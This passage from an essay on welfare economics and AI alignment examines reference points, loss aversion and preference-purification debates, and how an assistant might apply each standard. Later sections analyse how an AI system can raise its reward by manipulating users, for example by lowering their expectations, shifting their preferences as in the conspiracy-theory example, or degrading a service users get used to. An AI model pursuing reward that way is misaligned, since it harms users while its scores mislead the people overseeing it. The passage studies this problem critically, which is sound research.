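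This is evidence against the claim that such choices rest mainly on ignorance of adaptation. If they did, changing what people believed about life with a disability should have changed their choices. The result fits better with the view that people want to walk, or to live without a bag, for reasons besides mood. However, a nonsignificant result does not prove that the effect is zero, and a short exercise may change a rating without making anyone imagine ten years in a wheelchair. Participants may also have raised their ratings because they guessed the exercise's purpose. Ignorance may still have some influence, but the experiment gives a learner no grounds for discounting these choices heavily.

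Informing people can fail for other reasons. Loewenstein and Ubel report that patients choose differently if they hear about a treatment's risks before its benefits, and that stories from other patients can lead them to ignore more informative statistics.

In one study, people chose between two operations for colon cancer. Both cured 80 per cent of patients without complications. With the first operation, the other 20 per cent died. With the second, 16 per cent died and 4 per cent survived with one of four complications, such as a colostomy or a wound that took a year to heal. More than nine people in ten said they would rather have each of the complications than die, but most chose the first operation. For every 100 patients, the first operation leads to four more deaths and four fewer complications. Ubel and colleagues tried several ways to change people's minds, with little success.

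This is one of the clearest mistakes a learner could find, because the choice conflicts with the person's own ranking of the outcomes. Even so, Loewenstein and Ubel admit that correcting it involves a value judgment. If people resist correction here, they may also resist it where the facts are less clear.

A designer must also decide whom to inform. *Effect of adaptive abilities on utilities, direct or mediated by mental health?* argues that if patients' valuations already reflect adaptation, treating their illness will seem to help them less and will be harder to justify. Members of the public have not adapted, but they know less about the illness and may fail to anticipate adaptation. Loewenstein and Ubel would tell people as accurately as possible how others feel in each condition, then let them decide by whatever standard they like. For public spending, they suggest having a random sample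 of citizens hear from experts and discuss the question at length.

### Is there a consistent preference underneath?

Removing errors from someone's choices reveals what she really prefers only if she has a consistent preference to begin with. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, doubt that people always have one. "Preference purification" is their term for attempts to reconstruct what a person would choose if she reasoned without flaws. In their view, such attempts treat a person as a rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell, but psychology gives no reason to think this inner agent exists.

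Their main example is a man called Joe, who takes whichever of cream cake or fruit is at the front of a cafeteria counter. They imagine a second man who feels everything Joe feels but has perfect information, attention, intelligence and self-control. He knows exactly what the fruit would do for his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. He still feels drawn to whatever is at the front, and if these facts do not settle which is better for him, he breaks no rule of reasoning by taking it. Perfect reasoning therefore need not make his choice independent of the display, and a learner that removed all of Joe's errors might still find two preferences, one for each display.

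Infante and colleagues see the same difficulty in the mug experiments, which do not show whether the sellers' price is too high or the choosers' price is too low.

They apply the argument to Bleichrodt and colleagues' method using a puzzle devised by the economist Maurice Allais. People first choose between 500,000 dollars for certain and a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of 2.5 million, an 89 per cent chance of 500,000 and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. They then choose between an 11 per cent chance of 500,000 and a 10 per cent chance of 2.5 million. Many take the certain money in the first case and the chance of the larger prize in the second, a combination that expected utility theory rules out.

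Prospect theory can explain this pattern by how people weight probabilities. With the function used above, going from a 99 per cent chance to certainty adds about 0.088 to the weight, while going from 10 to 11 per cent adds only 0.009. A corrected model replaces these weights with the true probabilities. But people in these experiments know the true probabilities, because the question includes them. Infante and colleagues conclude that such people only behave as if they held false beliefs, so there may be no reasoning error to correct.

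Some people do change their answers on reflection. Leonard Savage, who helped to found modern expected utility theory, at first gave the inconsistent answers himself. He then rewrote the gambles as a draw from 100 lottery tickets and saw that 89 of the tickets paid the same whichever option he chose. So he only had to decide whether he would exchange a guaranteed 500,000 dollars for a 10-in-11 chance of 2.5 million. He would not, so he reversed his second answer and said that he had corrected an error. Infante and colleagues see nothing wrong with this, but they point out that Savage had added a third intuition and used it to choose between the other two. Someone else might reflect just as carefully and end up with the opposite answers.

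Infante and colleagues describe someone who never exchanges anything she owns. No fixed ranking of goods can explain her behaviour, but nobody can take anything from her by trading. They use her case to answer the argument that inconsistent preferences must be errors because other people could exploit them through a series of trades.

*On the Econ within* (Hausman, 2016) disputes the critique. Hausman, who had defended purification in an earlier book, questions the claims that purified preferences lack a psychological basis, that there is little evidence about them, and that policy should make it easier for people to choose instead of satisfying such preferences. Purification may not need an inner agent. A person's preferences can conflict whether or not a hidden part of her mind has already resolved the conflict, and someone acting for her may have good reason to look for the smallest change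 that makes them consistent. But several changes may be equally small. For example, lowering the seller's price to match the chooser's is no smaller a change than raising the chooser's price to match the seller's.

Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are plainly mistakes, such as paying more than necessary for the same electricity. They would also accept a more modest form of Bleichrodt and colleagues' method. For example, a doctor who must treat an unconscious patient may have only the patient's inconsistent answers to an old survey. She can use the formula to turn them into one usable number, much as a statistician assigns a single home address to someone who has two. Bleichrodt and colleagues sometimes defend their method in similar terms, acknowledging that it is controversial whether true underlying preferences exist.

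The critique shows that a correction formula cannot establish that someone has consistent preferences, because the formula will produce a single number from anyone's answers. The value of 0.65 for back pain may be a reasonable convention when nobody can consult the patient, but that doesn't mean it reflects what she wants. The critique does not rule out consistent preferences, and in the colon cancer study people's ranking of the outcomes shows fairly clearly which choice was the mistake.

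### What each correction would require of an AI system

Suppose an AI system advises the woman with back pain on treatment. She has said she would accept at most a 10 per cent risk of death for a cure. Suppose also that the moods of people with her condition are, on average, worth 97 per cent of healthy people's. The table shows what the system would recommend if the only question were whether to have one of two operations.

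| Basis for the advice | Data needed | What counts as error | Operation with a 5% risk | Operation with a 20% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her stated limit | Her answer | Nothing | Yes | No |
| Felt experience | Moods with and without the pain | Choosing anything but the best total of feelings | No | No |
| Corrected choice | Her answer, baseline, loss aversion and probability weights | Departing from expected utility | Yes | Yes |
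| Informed choice | Her answer after learning the facts | Lacking or misunderstanding information | As she then decides | As she then decides |

The two corrections that calculate an answer for her give results that differ from her own choice in opposite directions. A system that went by her moods would accept a risk of no more than 3 per cent, because the operation would improve her mood so little, and would advise against an operation she wants. A system that corrected her choice would value her present life at 0.65 and accept any risk below 35 per cent. Because it classified her fear of dying as a bias, it would recommend an operation twice as dangerous as the worst she said she would accept.

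To use moods, the system would need records from people before and after treatment, since patients who choose surgery may differ from those who don't. Ratings from 0 to 6 also don't show the zero point, the mood at which being alive is no better than being dead. The system would have to set that point before it could weigh a better mood against a risk of death.

The corrected choice requires less data about other people but much more about her. The system would have to ask her enough questions to estimate her λ and probability weights, and to find out whether her baseline is her present pain or her former health. Her answer to the gamble fits either baseline, so the system could not infer the baseline from it. For a robot deciding whether to risk two minutes on a shortcut, an average λ and a guessed baseline may be good enough, because a wrong guess does little harm and the user can easily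 object.

Asking again requires accurate information about how other patients live and feel, presented in a way that does not determine her answer. The system could describe the risks first on one day and the benefits first on another. If her answer changed with the order, that would reveal another framing effect but not which answer to use. The process also takes time, so she would probably tolerate it for an operation but not for every purchase.

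The correction formula could still help with that conversation. Instead of acting on the 35 per cent figure, the system could tell her that her other answers suggest she gives a small risk of death more weight than its probability alone justifies, and ask whether she wants to reconsider her limit. Bleichrodt and colleagues recommend their corrected values only where such an exchange is impossible. If she hears the explanation and still says 10 per cent, the system has no new evidence that her limit is a mistake.

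## Proposals that defer to people's choices

If the woman with back pain hears the explanation and still says 10 per cent, an adviser can defer to her by acting on that answer. The woman with the mug is harder to defer to, because her choices conflict. She will pay up to 3 dollars for a mug, but once she owns it she won't sell it for less than 6. Some economists would act only on the comparisons where all her choices agree. Others would stop ranking outcomes on her behalf and look instead at what she is free to choose.

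### Options that she never chooses

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, which they revised for publication in 2009, developed the rule based on agreement. They describe each decision by the options available and by the frame, which is any condition that may influence the choice but that should not matter to someone choosing on the person's behalf. The order of a list, a default option and the label "status quo" are typical frames. Their criterion is:

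x is better than y if she never chooses y when x is available, whatever the frame.

In the mug example, the options are a mug and a sum of money, and the two frames are buying and selling. If the sum is below 3 dollars, she prefers the mug in both frames, so the mug is better. If it is above 6 dollars, she prefers the money in both, so the money is better. Between 3 and 6 dollars, she keeps the mug if she owns it and keeps her money if she doesn't, so neither is better. An assistant would therefore record that a mug is worth at least 3 dollars and at most 6 to her.

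Bernheim and Rangel define welfare in terms of choice itself, so this range is not an estimate of a hidden true value, which her trades cannot reveal. In their view, choices can guide a planner because they are choices, whether or not they reveal anything else. An assistant using their rule does not need to estimate λ or decide which of her two prices contains the error.

They prove that the criterion never ranks options in a circle. Suppose x is better than y, y better than z, and z better than x. If she had all three in front of her, she could not choose any of them, because she never chooses an option when a better one is available. But she has to choose something, so the circle is impossible.

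The criterion also never implies that she chose wrongly. If she would choose an option from a menu in at least one frame, nothing else on that menu counts as better. Bernheim and Rangel show that no other rule with this property ranks more pairs of options. For example, a rule that ranked the mug above 4 dollars would imply that she chooses wrongly when, as a buyer, she keeps the 4 dollars. Ranking the mug against any amount between 3 and 6 dollars therefore requires setting aside some of her choices.

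### How much guidance is left

If prices are spread evenly from 0 to 9 dollars, an assistant has no verdict on a third of them. If a person would buy something for up to 100 dollars, the typical ratio of 2.6 between selling and buying prices leaves the assistant with no verdict on prices between 100 and 260 dollars. Bernheim and Rangel prove that this range narrows to the standard answer as a person's choices become more consistent. The criterion is therefore most precise for people like the sportscard dealers, whose baseline already has little effect on their choices.

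Bernheim and Rangel's criterion gives almost no guidance for some decisions. Suppose a person always gives everything after today 95 per cent of the weight she gives to today, with no further discounting. If every way of making the decision counts, including in daily steps, those 5 per cent cuts can compound. By their formula, a reward thirty days away then has to be worth about 4.7 times as much as one today before waiting is clearly better, and a reward a year away has to be worth over 100 million times as much. Bernheim and Rangel accept that the criterion may help with short delays but not with saving for retirement, unless some of the choices are excluded.

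More data can make the problem worse, because observing the woman in another frame can remove a verdict but never add one. If she once sold a mug for 1 dollar while packing to move house, the range becomes 1 to 6 dollars. An assistant that saw its user in every mood would collect many exceptions like this. Random slips are worse still, because under the Boltzmann rule a person picks each option some of the time, and the criterion then ranks no option above another. A designer has to fit a model of her choices and remove the noise before applying the criterion, which again requires an assumption about what counts as error.

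The unambiguous-choice criterion also gives a different result from Reck and Seibold's for the shopper who buys 6 units when her reference point is 6 and 4 units when it is 4. They found that lowering the reference point helps her whether her loss aversion is an error or a preference. Under the criterion, neither amount is better, because she chooses each in one frame when she could have had the other. Bernheim and Rangel show that a change of frame alone is never a clear gain or a clear loss. Reck and Seibold can reach a conclusion because they assume that people overweight losses.

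### Leaving out choices based on a misunderstanding

Bernheim and Rangel allow an analyst to exclude a choice if the person misunderstood her options. Their example is an American visitor to Britain who looks left before stepping into the road, although she knows that traffic comes from the right. She steps out because she thinks the road is clear, so her choice is not evidence that she wanted to be hit.

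Bernheim, in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2016), gives a more exact test. A choice is a mistake if the person's understanding of her options conflicts with the information she has, and if she would choose differently from the same options once she understood them. In his example, Norma once looked into a red box of apples and a yellow box of pears, but now thinks the yellow box holds bananas. She picks it because she prefers bananas to apples. If she also prefers pears to apples, she has made the right choice for the wrong reason. Her choice is a mistake only if she would take the red box after looking again.

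The test does not refer to true preferences, because that would make it circular. Like the critics of preference purification, Bernheim doubts that people have a complete ranking in their heads. He thinks they weigh the different parts of their experience only when they have to make a choice or answer a question, and that the weights may depend on the context.

The test excludes neither price for the mug. The woman knows what a mug is and what 4.50 dollars will buy, so the range remains 3 to 6 dollars. She may still overestimate how much she would miss the mug, which can count as a misunderstanding, but to exclude her selling price we would also need evidence that she would sell for less if she forecast correctly. The exercise on adaptation did not significantly change people's choices, so on that evidence their sacrifices to avoid a disability also count.

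The colon cancer study shows a weakness in the test. Most participants chose an operation that conflicted with their own ranking of the outcomes, and explanations did little to change their minds. If a person would make the same choice however well she understood it, the choice does not count as a mistake under the test, and a designer who wanted to correct it would need another reason.

### Judging by opportunity

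Robert Sugden, a critic of preference purification, proposes a different standard in *The Community of Advantage* (2018). He addresses people looking for arrangements that each of them could accept, rather than a planner who wants to know what is good for them. His central claim is that having more opportunity is in a person's interest, whatever she turns out to want. One menu offers more opportunity than another if it contains everything on the other and something extra.

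This standard does not require consistent preferences. Joe, who takes whatever is at the front of the cafeteria counter, can have either the cake or the fruit wherever they are placed, so moving them does not change his opportunities. The woman with the mug should be free to sell when someone offers her 6 dollars and to buy when someone will accept 3. Sugden describes a responsible person as one who treats her past, present and future choices as her own, even if they are inconsistent.

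The hardest case for this view is a person who loses money by choosing inconsistently. Suppose a man buys a mug for 6 dollars every evening and sells it for 3 every morning. He loses 3 dollars a day, even though he is free to refuse each trade. Competition would reduce his losses, since another trader could profit by selling to him for 5 dollars or buying from him for 4. But if he still loses money, the opportunity criterion gives no reason to take either trade away from him. People who value freedom of choice for its own sake may accept that, but it will not satisfy anyone who values freedom mainly because it helps people get what they want.

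More options can also make choosing harder. Bernheim and Rangel describe a person who picks strawberry jam when there is only one other flavour, whichever it is, but takes nothing when there are thirty. The larger menu offers her more opportunity, because it includes everything on the smaller one. Under their criterion, taking strawberry jam and taking nothing are both defensible choices from the thirty, because she has chosen each when the other was available.

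### What an assistant would do

Suppose mugs trade at 4.50 dollars. An assistant that uses the unambiguous-choice criterion finds no clear improvement in either buying or selling one. If it acts only on clear improvements, the woman keeps whatever she has. It would buy her a mug if the price fell to 2.50 dollars and sell hers if the price rose to 7 dollars.

This is how an assistant would behave if it assumed that she values not losing things. But the result comes from the rule about inaction, because the criterion itself does not favour leaving things alone. An assistant told to break ties in favour of holding cash would sell her mug for 4.50, and the criterion would not count that as a loss. So the designer has chosen a baseline by deciding what the assistant does when the criterion gives no verdict.

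An assistant that follows Sugden would look for good prices, show her both possible trades and make each of them easy. It could also let her leave an instruction to buy below 3 dollars and sell above 6. It would not need to know what a mug is worth to her. The approach works less well if she is unconscious, or if she has asked the assistant to choose a present for her sister, because the criterion ranks menus and does not say which item to take from one. (She could hardly want to approve every small decision either, since avoiding them is one reason to have an assistant.)

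### Whether people knowingly choose less happiness

Deferring to people's choices would be hard to defend if people chose against their own happiness only by mistake. The main evidence that they sometimes do so on purpose comes from Benjamin, Heffetz, Kimball and Rees-Jones, in *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier? What Do You Think You Would Choose?* (2012). They described pairs of options to patients in a Denver doctor's waiting room, students at Cornell and participants in a national telephone survey, and asked which option they would choose and which would give them a happier or more satisfying life. One pair was a job paying 80,000 dollars a year with 7.5 hours of sleep a night and a job paying 140,000 dollars with 6 hours.

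The two answers agreed 83 per cent of the time on average. Agreement varied from well below 50 per cent to above 95 per cent, depending on the options, the group and how the researchers asked about well-being. In the two-job example, people whose answers differed mostly chose the higher salary but predicted they would be happier with more sleep.

A wrong forecast does not easily explain this, because someone who overestimates how happy the money will make her should give the same wrong answer to both questions. After controlling for predicted happiness, Benjamin and colleagues found that other predictions still helped to explain people's choices, including predictions about their sense of purpose, control over their lives, family's happiness and social status.

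The choices were hypothetical, and some of the disagreement must be carelessness, but carelessness alone would not produce differences that run mostly in one direction. A person might also expect to take the salary and think it a mistake. The same four researchers later surveyed more than 500 American medical students who had just submitted their real rankings of hospital training posts. The trade-offs in those rankings again differed substantially from the ones that would have maximised the students' predicted well-being. Life satisfaction came closer to the students' choices than happiness did.

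These results support some deference, but they also show that predicted happiness is a good guide to most choices. Bernheim suggests that when people misjudge how a long commute will feel, reports of well-being from actual commuters can help predict where those people would have chosen to live had they known what it was like. For the woman who bought the house, a learner could combine mood, satisfaction and other reports, weighting each by how well it predicts informed choices, without having to determine which one measures true happiness.

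We can't tell from either study which baseline to use. The survey did not vary what people already had, and someone who now earns $140,000 may see the job that would leave them better rested as a $60,000 loss.

### Someone has to choose the frame

Bernheim and Rangel conclude that choices between choices cannot settle conflicts like the one over the mug. Suppose the assistant asks the woman which of her two prices should count. She has to answer either while she owns a mug or while she doesn't, so her answer is one more choice made in a frame. If the assistant treats the answer like her other choices, adding it to the record can only remove verdicts. If the assistant gives the answer priority, the designer has decided that this kind of choice outranks the others. Asking her whether the answer should have priority raises the same problem.

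Deciding what counts as a frame is just as difficult. Bernheim and Rangel suggest asking what stays the same when somebody else makes the decision. A red car is red whoever picks it, so its colour belongs to the outcome. The time at which a person chooses has a different meaning if a planner chooses for them, so Bernheim and Rangel treat it as part of the frame.

It is unclear whether ownership is part of the outcome or part of the frame. If the assistant sells her mug, she has lost a mug, even though she didn't make the decision. If that loss is part of the outcome, her two prices don't conflict, because getting a mug and giving one up are different events. Her choices then settle what the assistant should do at every price. It shouldn't buy a mug for more than 3 dollars or sell hers for less than 6. But if owning the mug only changes how she looks at the decision, ownership is a frame,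 and her choices don't settle what to do between those prices. Bernheim proposes asking people what they care about. That may help, but the dispute over whether loss aversion is an error or a value then returns as a dispute over how to describe the options.

Experiments with human raters show how much the frame can matter. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to make people's comparisons fit the model that a learner assumes. Participants learned a game in which a vehicle loses a point for each move, gains a point for each coin and gains 50 for reaching its goal. They then compared pairs of short paths.

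The researchers considered two ways to judge a path. Partial return counts only the points collected along it. Regret measures how far the path falls short of the best possible play, including what the vehicle can still earn afterwards. If one path collects a coin but leads away from the goal, and another heads straight for the goal, the first does better on partial return and the second does better on regret. The two measures use different baselines, and neither is one the rater already had in mind.

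In one experiment, the researchers displayed each path's partial return or regret without telling people to use it. In another, they taught people to calculate one of these measures and gave them feedback on practice pairs. In a third, they changed only the question. The control group read "Which path do you prefer?", while the others read "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" The table gives the percentage of comparisons that matched the intended measure, first for the control group and then for the group the researchers tried to influence.

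| What the researchers changed | People per group | Towards partial return | Towards regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information shown | 39 to 43 | 48.6 → 75.3 | 55.9 → 75.8 |
| Training | 10 | 53.7 → 75.5 | 68.8 → 75.4 |
| Training, then a different game | 10 | 60.0 → 86.3 | 72.9 → 72.6 |
| Wording of the question | 9 | 54.8 → 65.2 | 69.9 → 68.7 |

Showing people the figures had the largest effects, but a designer could not do this in practice, because the figures come from the reward function that the learner is trying to find. Training also worked, although the effect of regret training did not carry over to a new game, perhaps because the calculation was tiring. Changing a few words in the question moved people about 10 percentage points towards partial return but had no clear effect in the other direction. The exact sizes of the training and wording effects are uncertain, because the groups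 were very small and the significance tests were based on several hundred comparisons from only nine or ten people. In a further experiment with an element of chance, a question meant to favour one measure shifted people significantly towards a different one.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say they changed how people expressed their preferences, not the preferences themselves. This is plausible in the game, because the rules fix the points and everyone had learned them. Most of the changes also helped the learner recover a reward function that led to good play. Outside a game, nobody has the correct points to compare with, so a researcher cannot easily tell whether people are expressing their preferences more clearly or their preferences have changed.

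The training experiment gives some reason for concern, because people applied the partial-return rule fairly faithfully without being convinced by it. Both groups followed the rule they had learned in about 75 per cent of comparisons. But when they later rated how often they agreed with it, from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed), the average was 6.3 for regret and only 4.2 for partial return. A designer could probably train raters to value mugs as buyers do, or as owners do, and get consistent data either way, so a close fit would show that the training had worked but not that it had used the right baseline.

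Deliberate training has the advantage that other people can read the instructions and object to them. An ordinary question such as "Which do you prefer?" also sets a frame, but that frame isn't written down for others to examine.

### Mixing the standards, or replacing them

Loewenstein and Ubel would judge welfare by combining choice and experience in a way that depends on the case, because they don't think either can serve as the standard everywhere. An addict's choices deserve little weight when they make his life worse, while the colostomy patients' wish for normal bowel function deserves more weight than their moods suggest. Telling people how an outcome feels and then asking them again can help determine how much weight their choices deserve.

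Combining the two standards is a sensible way to avoid the worst results of each, but it does not produce a single baseline. At 4.50 dollars, the woman's choices about the mug conflict, and owning a mug is unlikely to have much lasting effect on her mood, so the combination gives no clear answer. When mood and choice both matter, somebody has to decide how much weight each gets in that kind of case. For public spending, Loewenstein and Ubel can leave this decision to well-informed citizens. An assistant that makes thousands of small decisions would need a rule for classifying them before it acts, and choosing that rule would raise the baseline question again.

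Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would give up preferences as the target of alignment. They propose that an AI system should follow norms that suit its role, such as that of a general assistant, and that the people affected could agree to. We already expect a broker not to sell a client's property without permission and a surgeon to explain an operation before asking for consent. An assistant with similar norms would not trade the woman's mug at 4.50 without asking her. It might also have a duty to present buying and selling evenly, or to tell her that her answers had changed with the wording.

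Unlike the formulas, norms like these tell an assistant what to do when it cannot establish what the mug is worth. But they have baselines of their own. A rule that requires consent for a change but not for leaving things as they are treats present ownership as the starting point. That is reasonable for property but less obviously right for a pension scheme, where an employee may never start to save if nothing changes.

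Agreement about norms can also depend on what people are used to. Suppose the two groups of Californian electricity customers, who mostly preferred the service they already had, needed to agree on one standard service. Each group would probably propose its own. To reach a fair agreement, they would need reasons that both groups could accept, such as what reliable power costs and who suffers most when it fails. A developer who asks users to agree on an assistant's norms would also need such reasons, because a vote might only record what most users had before.

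## When the AI system can change the baseline

So far, the baselines have come from a person's own circumstances: the mug she was given, the salary she expected, the power supply she was used to. An assistant she uses every day also affects what she expects and is used to. If the assistant learns from her reactions, it can raise its score by changing her baseline instead of improving what she gets.

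### A cheap way to raise the score

Suppose an assistant writes a weekly news summary. The user expects a quality of 8 and gets a 6. Her intrinsic utility equals the quality. Each point below her expectation subtracts 2 from her total utility, and each point above it adds 1.

| What the assistant does | Quality | Expected quality | Intrinsic utility | Gain-loss utility | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
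| Nothing new | 6 | 8 | 6 | −4 | 2 |
| Improves the summary | 7 | 8 | 7 | −2 | 5 |
| Lowers her expectation | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Lowers it further | 6 | 4 | 6 | +2 | 8 |

Lowering her expectation by 2 points adds more to the total than improving the summary by 1 point, and it may take only a sentence of warning. Prospect theory's value function likewise rises with the outcome and falls as the reference point rises, as Waldner, Kungurtsev and Ashimosi (2026) point out in *Noncooperative Human AI Agent Dynamics*. A lower reference point therefore makes any outcome look better.

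This holds even if loss aversion is an error rather than a real preference. In that case, a lower expectation is worth nothing in itself, but it may change what she does. If she expects an 8, she might spend an evening rewriting the summary, even though the improvement is worth less to her than the evening. With a lower expectation, she wouldn't do the rewrite. As with the shopper who bought 6 units, welfare rises on either view, provided that people overweight losses and Reck and Seibold's other conditions hold.

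If loss aversion is an error, lowering the user's expectations further has no benefit once she has stopped making the choice that leaves her worse off. But if gains and losses both count as welfare, every further drop in her expectations raises the total, and a user who expected nothing would score 12 for the same summary.

### When lowering expectations is wrong

Sometimes there is nothing wrong with changing a person's baseline. A surgeon should correct a patient who expects to be running again in two weeks. True bad news may even help people adapt, as it seemed to for patients who knew their colostomies were permanent.

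An assistant that falsely warns a user that a file will take two hours, then delivers it in one, will please her, but she may have postponed a phone call for no reason. People use their expectations to plan, and a score based on how pleased she is at delivery leaves out the harm of planning badly.

It is harder to say what is wrong when the assistant never says anything false. Suppose it does poor work for a month, and the user correctly comes to expect poor work. She stops complaining and looking for alternatives because the work no longer falls short of her expectations. Had she kept complaining, someone might have fixed the service.

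Most of the standards from earlier sections give no reason to object to the change in her expectations. Her mood recovers. Her options are the same, so Sugden's opportunity criterion detects no loss. Bernheim and Rangel count a change of frame alone as neither a clear gain nor a clear loss. Intrinsic utility falls with the quality of the work, but a learner cannot infer intrinsic utility from her choices without a normative assumption. To object to how her baseline moved, a designer must decide whether the user should judge the work by her old expectations or her new ones.

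### A model in which the person changes

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, provide a way to state that choice exactly. They start from the Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning, in which a system observes the state of the world, takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. Their version, the Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process, also describes the state of the person. It has five parts:

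- S, the possible states of the world
- Θ, the possible states of the person, each written θ
- A, the actions available to the system
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), the probability that the world moves to s′ and the person to θ′ when the system takes action a
- R_θ(s, a, s′), the reward that the person gives to this step when she is in state θ

A person's state, θ, includes anything that affects how she evaluates things, such as her preferences, beliefs and emotions, so it can include what she expects and what she is used to. Her next state, θ′, depends on the system's action, a, so the system's actions can change how she will judge its later ones.

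Carroll and colleagues call a situation normatively ambiguous if no policy is best when judged from every state the person could reach. Adding θ to the system's description of the world lets the system predict that a user's feelings will fade, but somebody still has to decide whether to count her evaluation from before or after the change.

Their simplest example is Bob, who can be in a natural or an influenced state. In each round, a system either shows him conspiracy theories, which puts him in the influenced state, or does nothing, which returns him to the natural one. Natural Bob rates being shown conspiracy theories at −100, and influenced Bob rates it at +100. No policy satisfies both, because natural Bob wants the system never to show him this material, even if he becomes a believer, and influenced Bob wants it always to do so, even if he stops believing.

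### Initial, real-time and final reward

A designer could score every round by the preferences Bob has in his starting state, score each round by the preferences he has at the time, or score the whole sequence by the preferences he has at the end. Carroll and colleagues call these targets initial, real-time and final reward. The table compares them over ten rounds, assuming that doing nothing always scores 0 and that Bob starts in his natural state.

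| Target | Show conspiracy theories every round | Do nothing | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial reward | −1,000 | 0 | Do nothing |
| Real-time reward | −100 + 900 = 800 | 0 | Show them |
| Final reward | 1,000 | 0 | Show them |

Under real-time reward, the system loses 100 in the first round, gets it back in the second and is ahead from the third. Final reward favours influence even more because it counts only the converted Bob's preferences, so showing him the material is the best policy even if there is only one round.

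Initial reward looks safe here because Bob starts in a state that most readers will approve of. If he starts as a believer, the best policy keeps him one and converts him again if he drifts away. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in. Training a new reward function from time to time may not help, since a locked-in Bob would ask for more of the same.

A system that maximises someone's initial reward can also push him away from his starting state. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate it if he became one. The system would encourage him to write poetry and keep him at it, although he would rate each step of that life at −10.

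Carroll and colleagues argue that developers already use versions of these targets without explicitly choosing them. Training a recommender system on clicks is close to maximising real-time reward, because each click reflects the user's preferences at that moment. Training a language model on raters' comparisons of finished answers is closer to final reward, since raters judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have flattered or misled them. Developers use something like initial reward if they learn a user's reward function once and then train a system on it over long simulated conversations. These matches are approximate and depend on simplifying assumptions.

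We cannot tell from the payoffs alone which target is right. Carroll and colleagues point out that the influence can seem desirable in a different story with the same structure and payoffs. Suppose that Bob hates his first run but enjoys running from then on. Most people would be glad that someone got him started.

### Eight targets and what goes wrong with each

Carroll and colleagues compare eight targets in all.

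| Target | Whose evaluation counts | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person as she is at each step | Rewards changing her into someone easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | The person as she is at the end | Ignores any objections she had along the way |
| Initial reward | The person as she was at the start | Can lock her in, or make her later self miserable |
| Natural shifts reward | The person as she would have become without the system | Gives no credit for helping her develop further, and can still reward harmful influence |
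| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each step, but the system may not alter how she changes | Often leaves inaction as the only choice |
| Myopic reward | The person now, looking one step ahead | Can still reward influence, and makes the system less capable |
| Privileged reward | One state that the designer considers correct | Requires the designer to defend that choice, and can still push her away from that state |
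| ParetoUD | Every state she could reach | Often leaves inaction as the only choice |

Looking only one step ahead prevents influence that increases reward only later, such as converting Bob for the sake of later rounds, but it also misses delayed harms. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which gets a reader's attention today and makes her trust the recommendations less tomorrow. A system with a longer horizon would learn to avoid clickbait, but the longer horizon also makes slow influence worthwhile. They prove this for a simple class of cases in which the person changes once and permanently. If the changed person gives a higher average reward than the original one ever could, then over a long enough period every optimal policy changes her.

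Their own proposal is ParetoUD, where UD stands for "unambiguously desirable". A policy qualifies only if, in every state the person could reach, they would rate it at least as highly as doing nothing. Among qualifying policies, the system picks one that cannot be improved as judged in one state without becoming worse as judged in another. The rule resembles Bernheim and Rangel's criterion, with states of the person in place of frames. It has the same weakness, and in Bob's case only doing nothing qualifies.

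Three of the eight targets also need a definition of "doing nothing", because they compare what happens with the system to what would happen if it did not act. The definition is easy for a new app but much less clear for an assistant that someone has relied on for five years, since switching it off would change their life more than leaving it on.

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, think that ParetoUD would often recommend inaction in practice. They accept that AI systems will influence what people want, and propose limits on how. One limit, reflective endorsement, requires a person's dissatisfaction with the whole course of events, judged by her final preferences, to stay below a set level. On its own, this has the same flaw as final reward, because a person who has come to expect very little may be satisfied with what she got. Kanwal and Tran combine it with other limits,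 including one against manipulation, and those would have to rule out lowering people's expectations.

### Getting used to a worse service

Bob comes to like what he once hated. Lowering a user's expectations requires a much smaller change, because she only has to stop minding. Suppose she is used to a service of quality 10, and the company running it cuts the quality to 6 to save money. In the earlier model of adaptation, she feels the difference between the current level and her baseline. If her baseline closes half the gap each month, the cut feels like −4 in the first month, −2 in the second and −1 in the third. The felt losses never add up to more than 8, however long the cut lasts.

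The table gives the results for a year. In the last column, the company's savings add 1 point a month to the system's score.

| Target | Keep the good service | Cut it | Cut it, with savings counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial reward | 0 | −48 | −36 |
| Real-time reward | 0 | −8 | +4 |
| Final reward | 0 | 0 | +12 |

Even a modest saving makes the cut worthwhile under real-time and final reward. After two years, the felt loss is still about 8, and the savings total 24.

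Unlike Bob, the user still ranks the two services in the same order after her baseline moves. If she is used to a 10, she rates the good service at 0 and the poor one at −4. If she is used to a 6, she rates them at +4 and 0. The good service is 4 points ahead either way, so the situation isn't normatively ambiguous. Real-time and final reward miss the decline because they compare ratings she gave with different baselines. Carroll and colleagues note that maximising real-time reward can conflict even with a policy that the person would choose in every state.

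A designer can therefore detect this kind of decline by asking the user to compare the old service with the new one, instead of asking her to rate the one she has. The comparison works only if she has used both versions recently enough to judge them. Someone who joined after the cut would have to try the old one first. ParetoUD would rule out the cut, as long as "doing nothing" means keeping the service as it was.

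Comparisons are less helpful when she has to give up something else to get the better service. Suppose a faster version is like the mug, and someone without it would pay at most $3 a month for it, while someone used to it would not give it up for less than $6. At $4.50, whether she prefers the faster version to the money depends on which version she has been using. A company could then get her to choose the faster version by offering her a free month of it. The company would profit by raising her baseline, so a rule against lowering expectations would not be enough.

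### Recommender systems and their users

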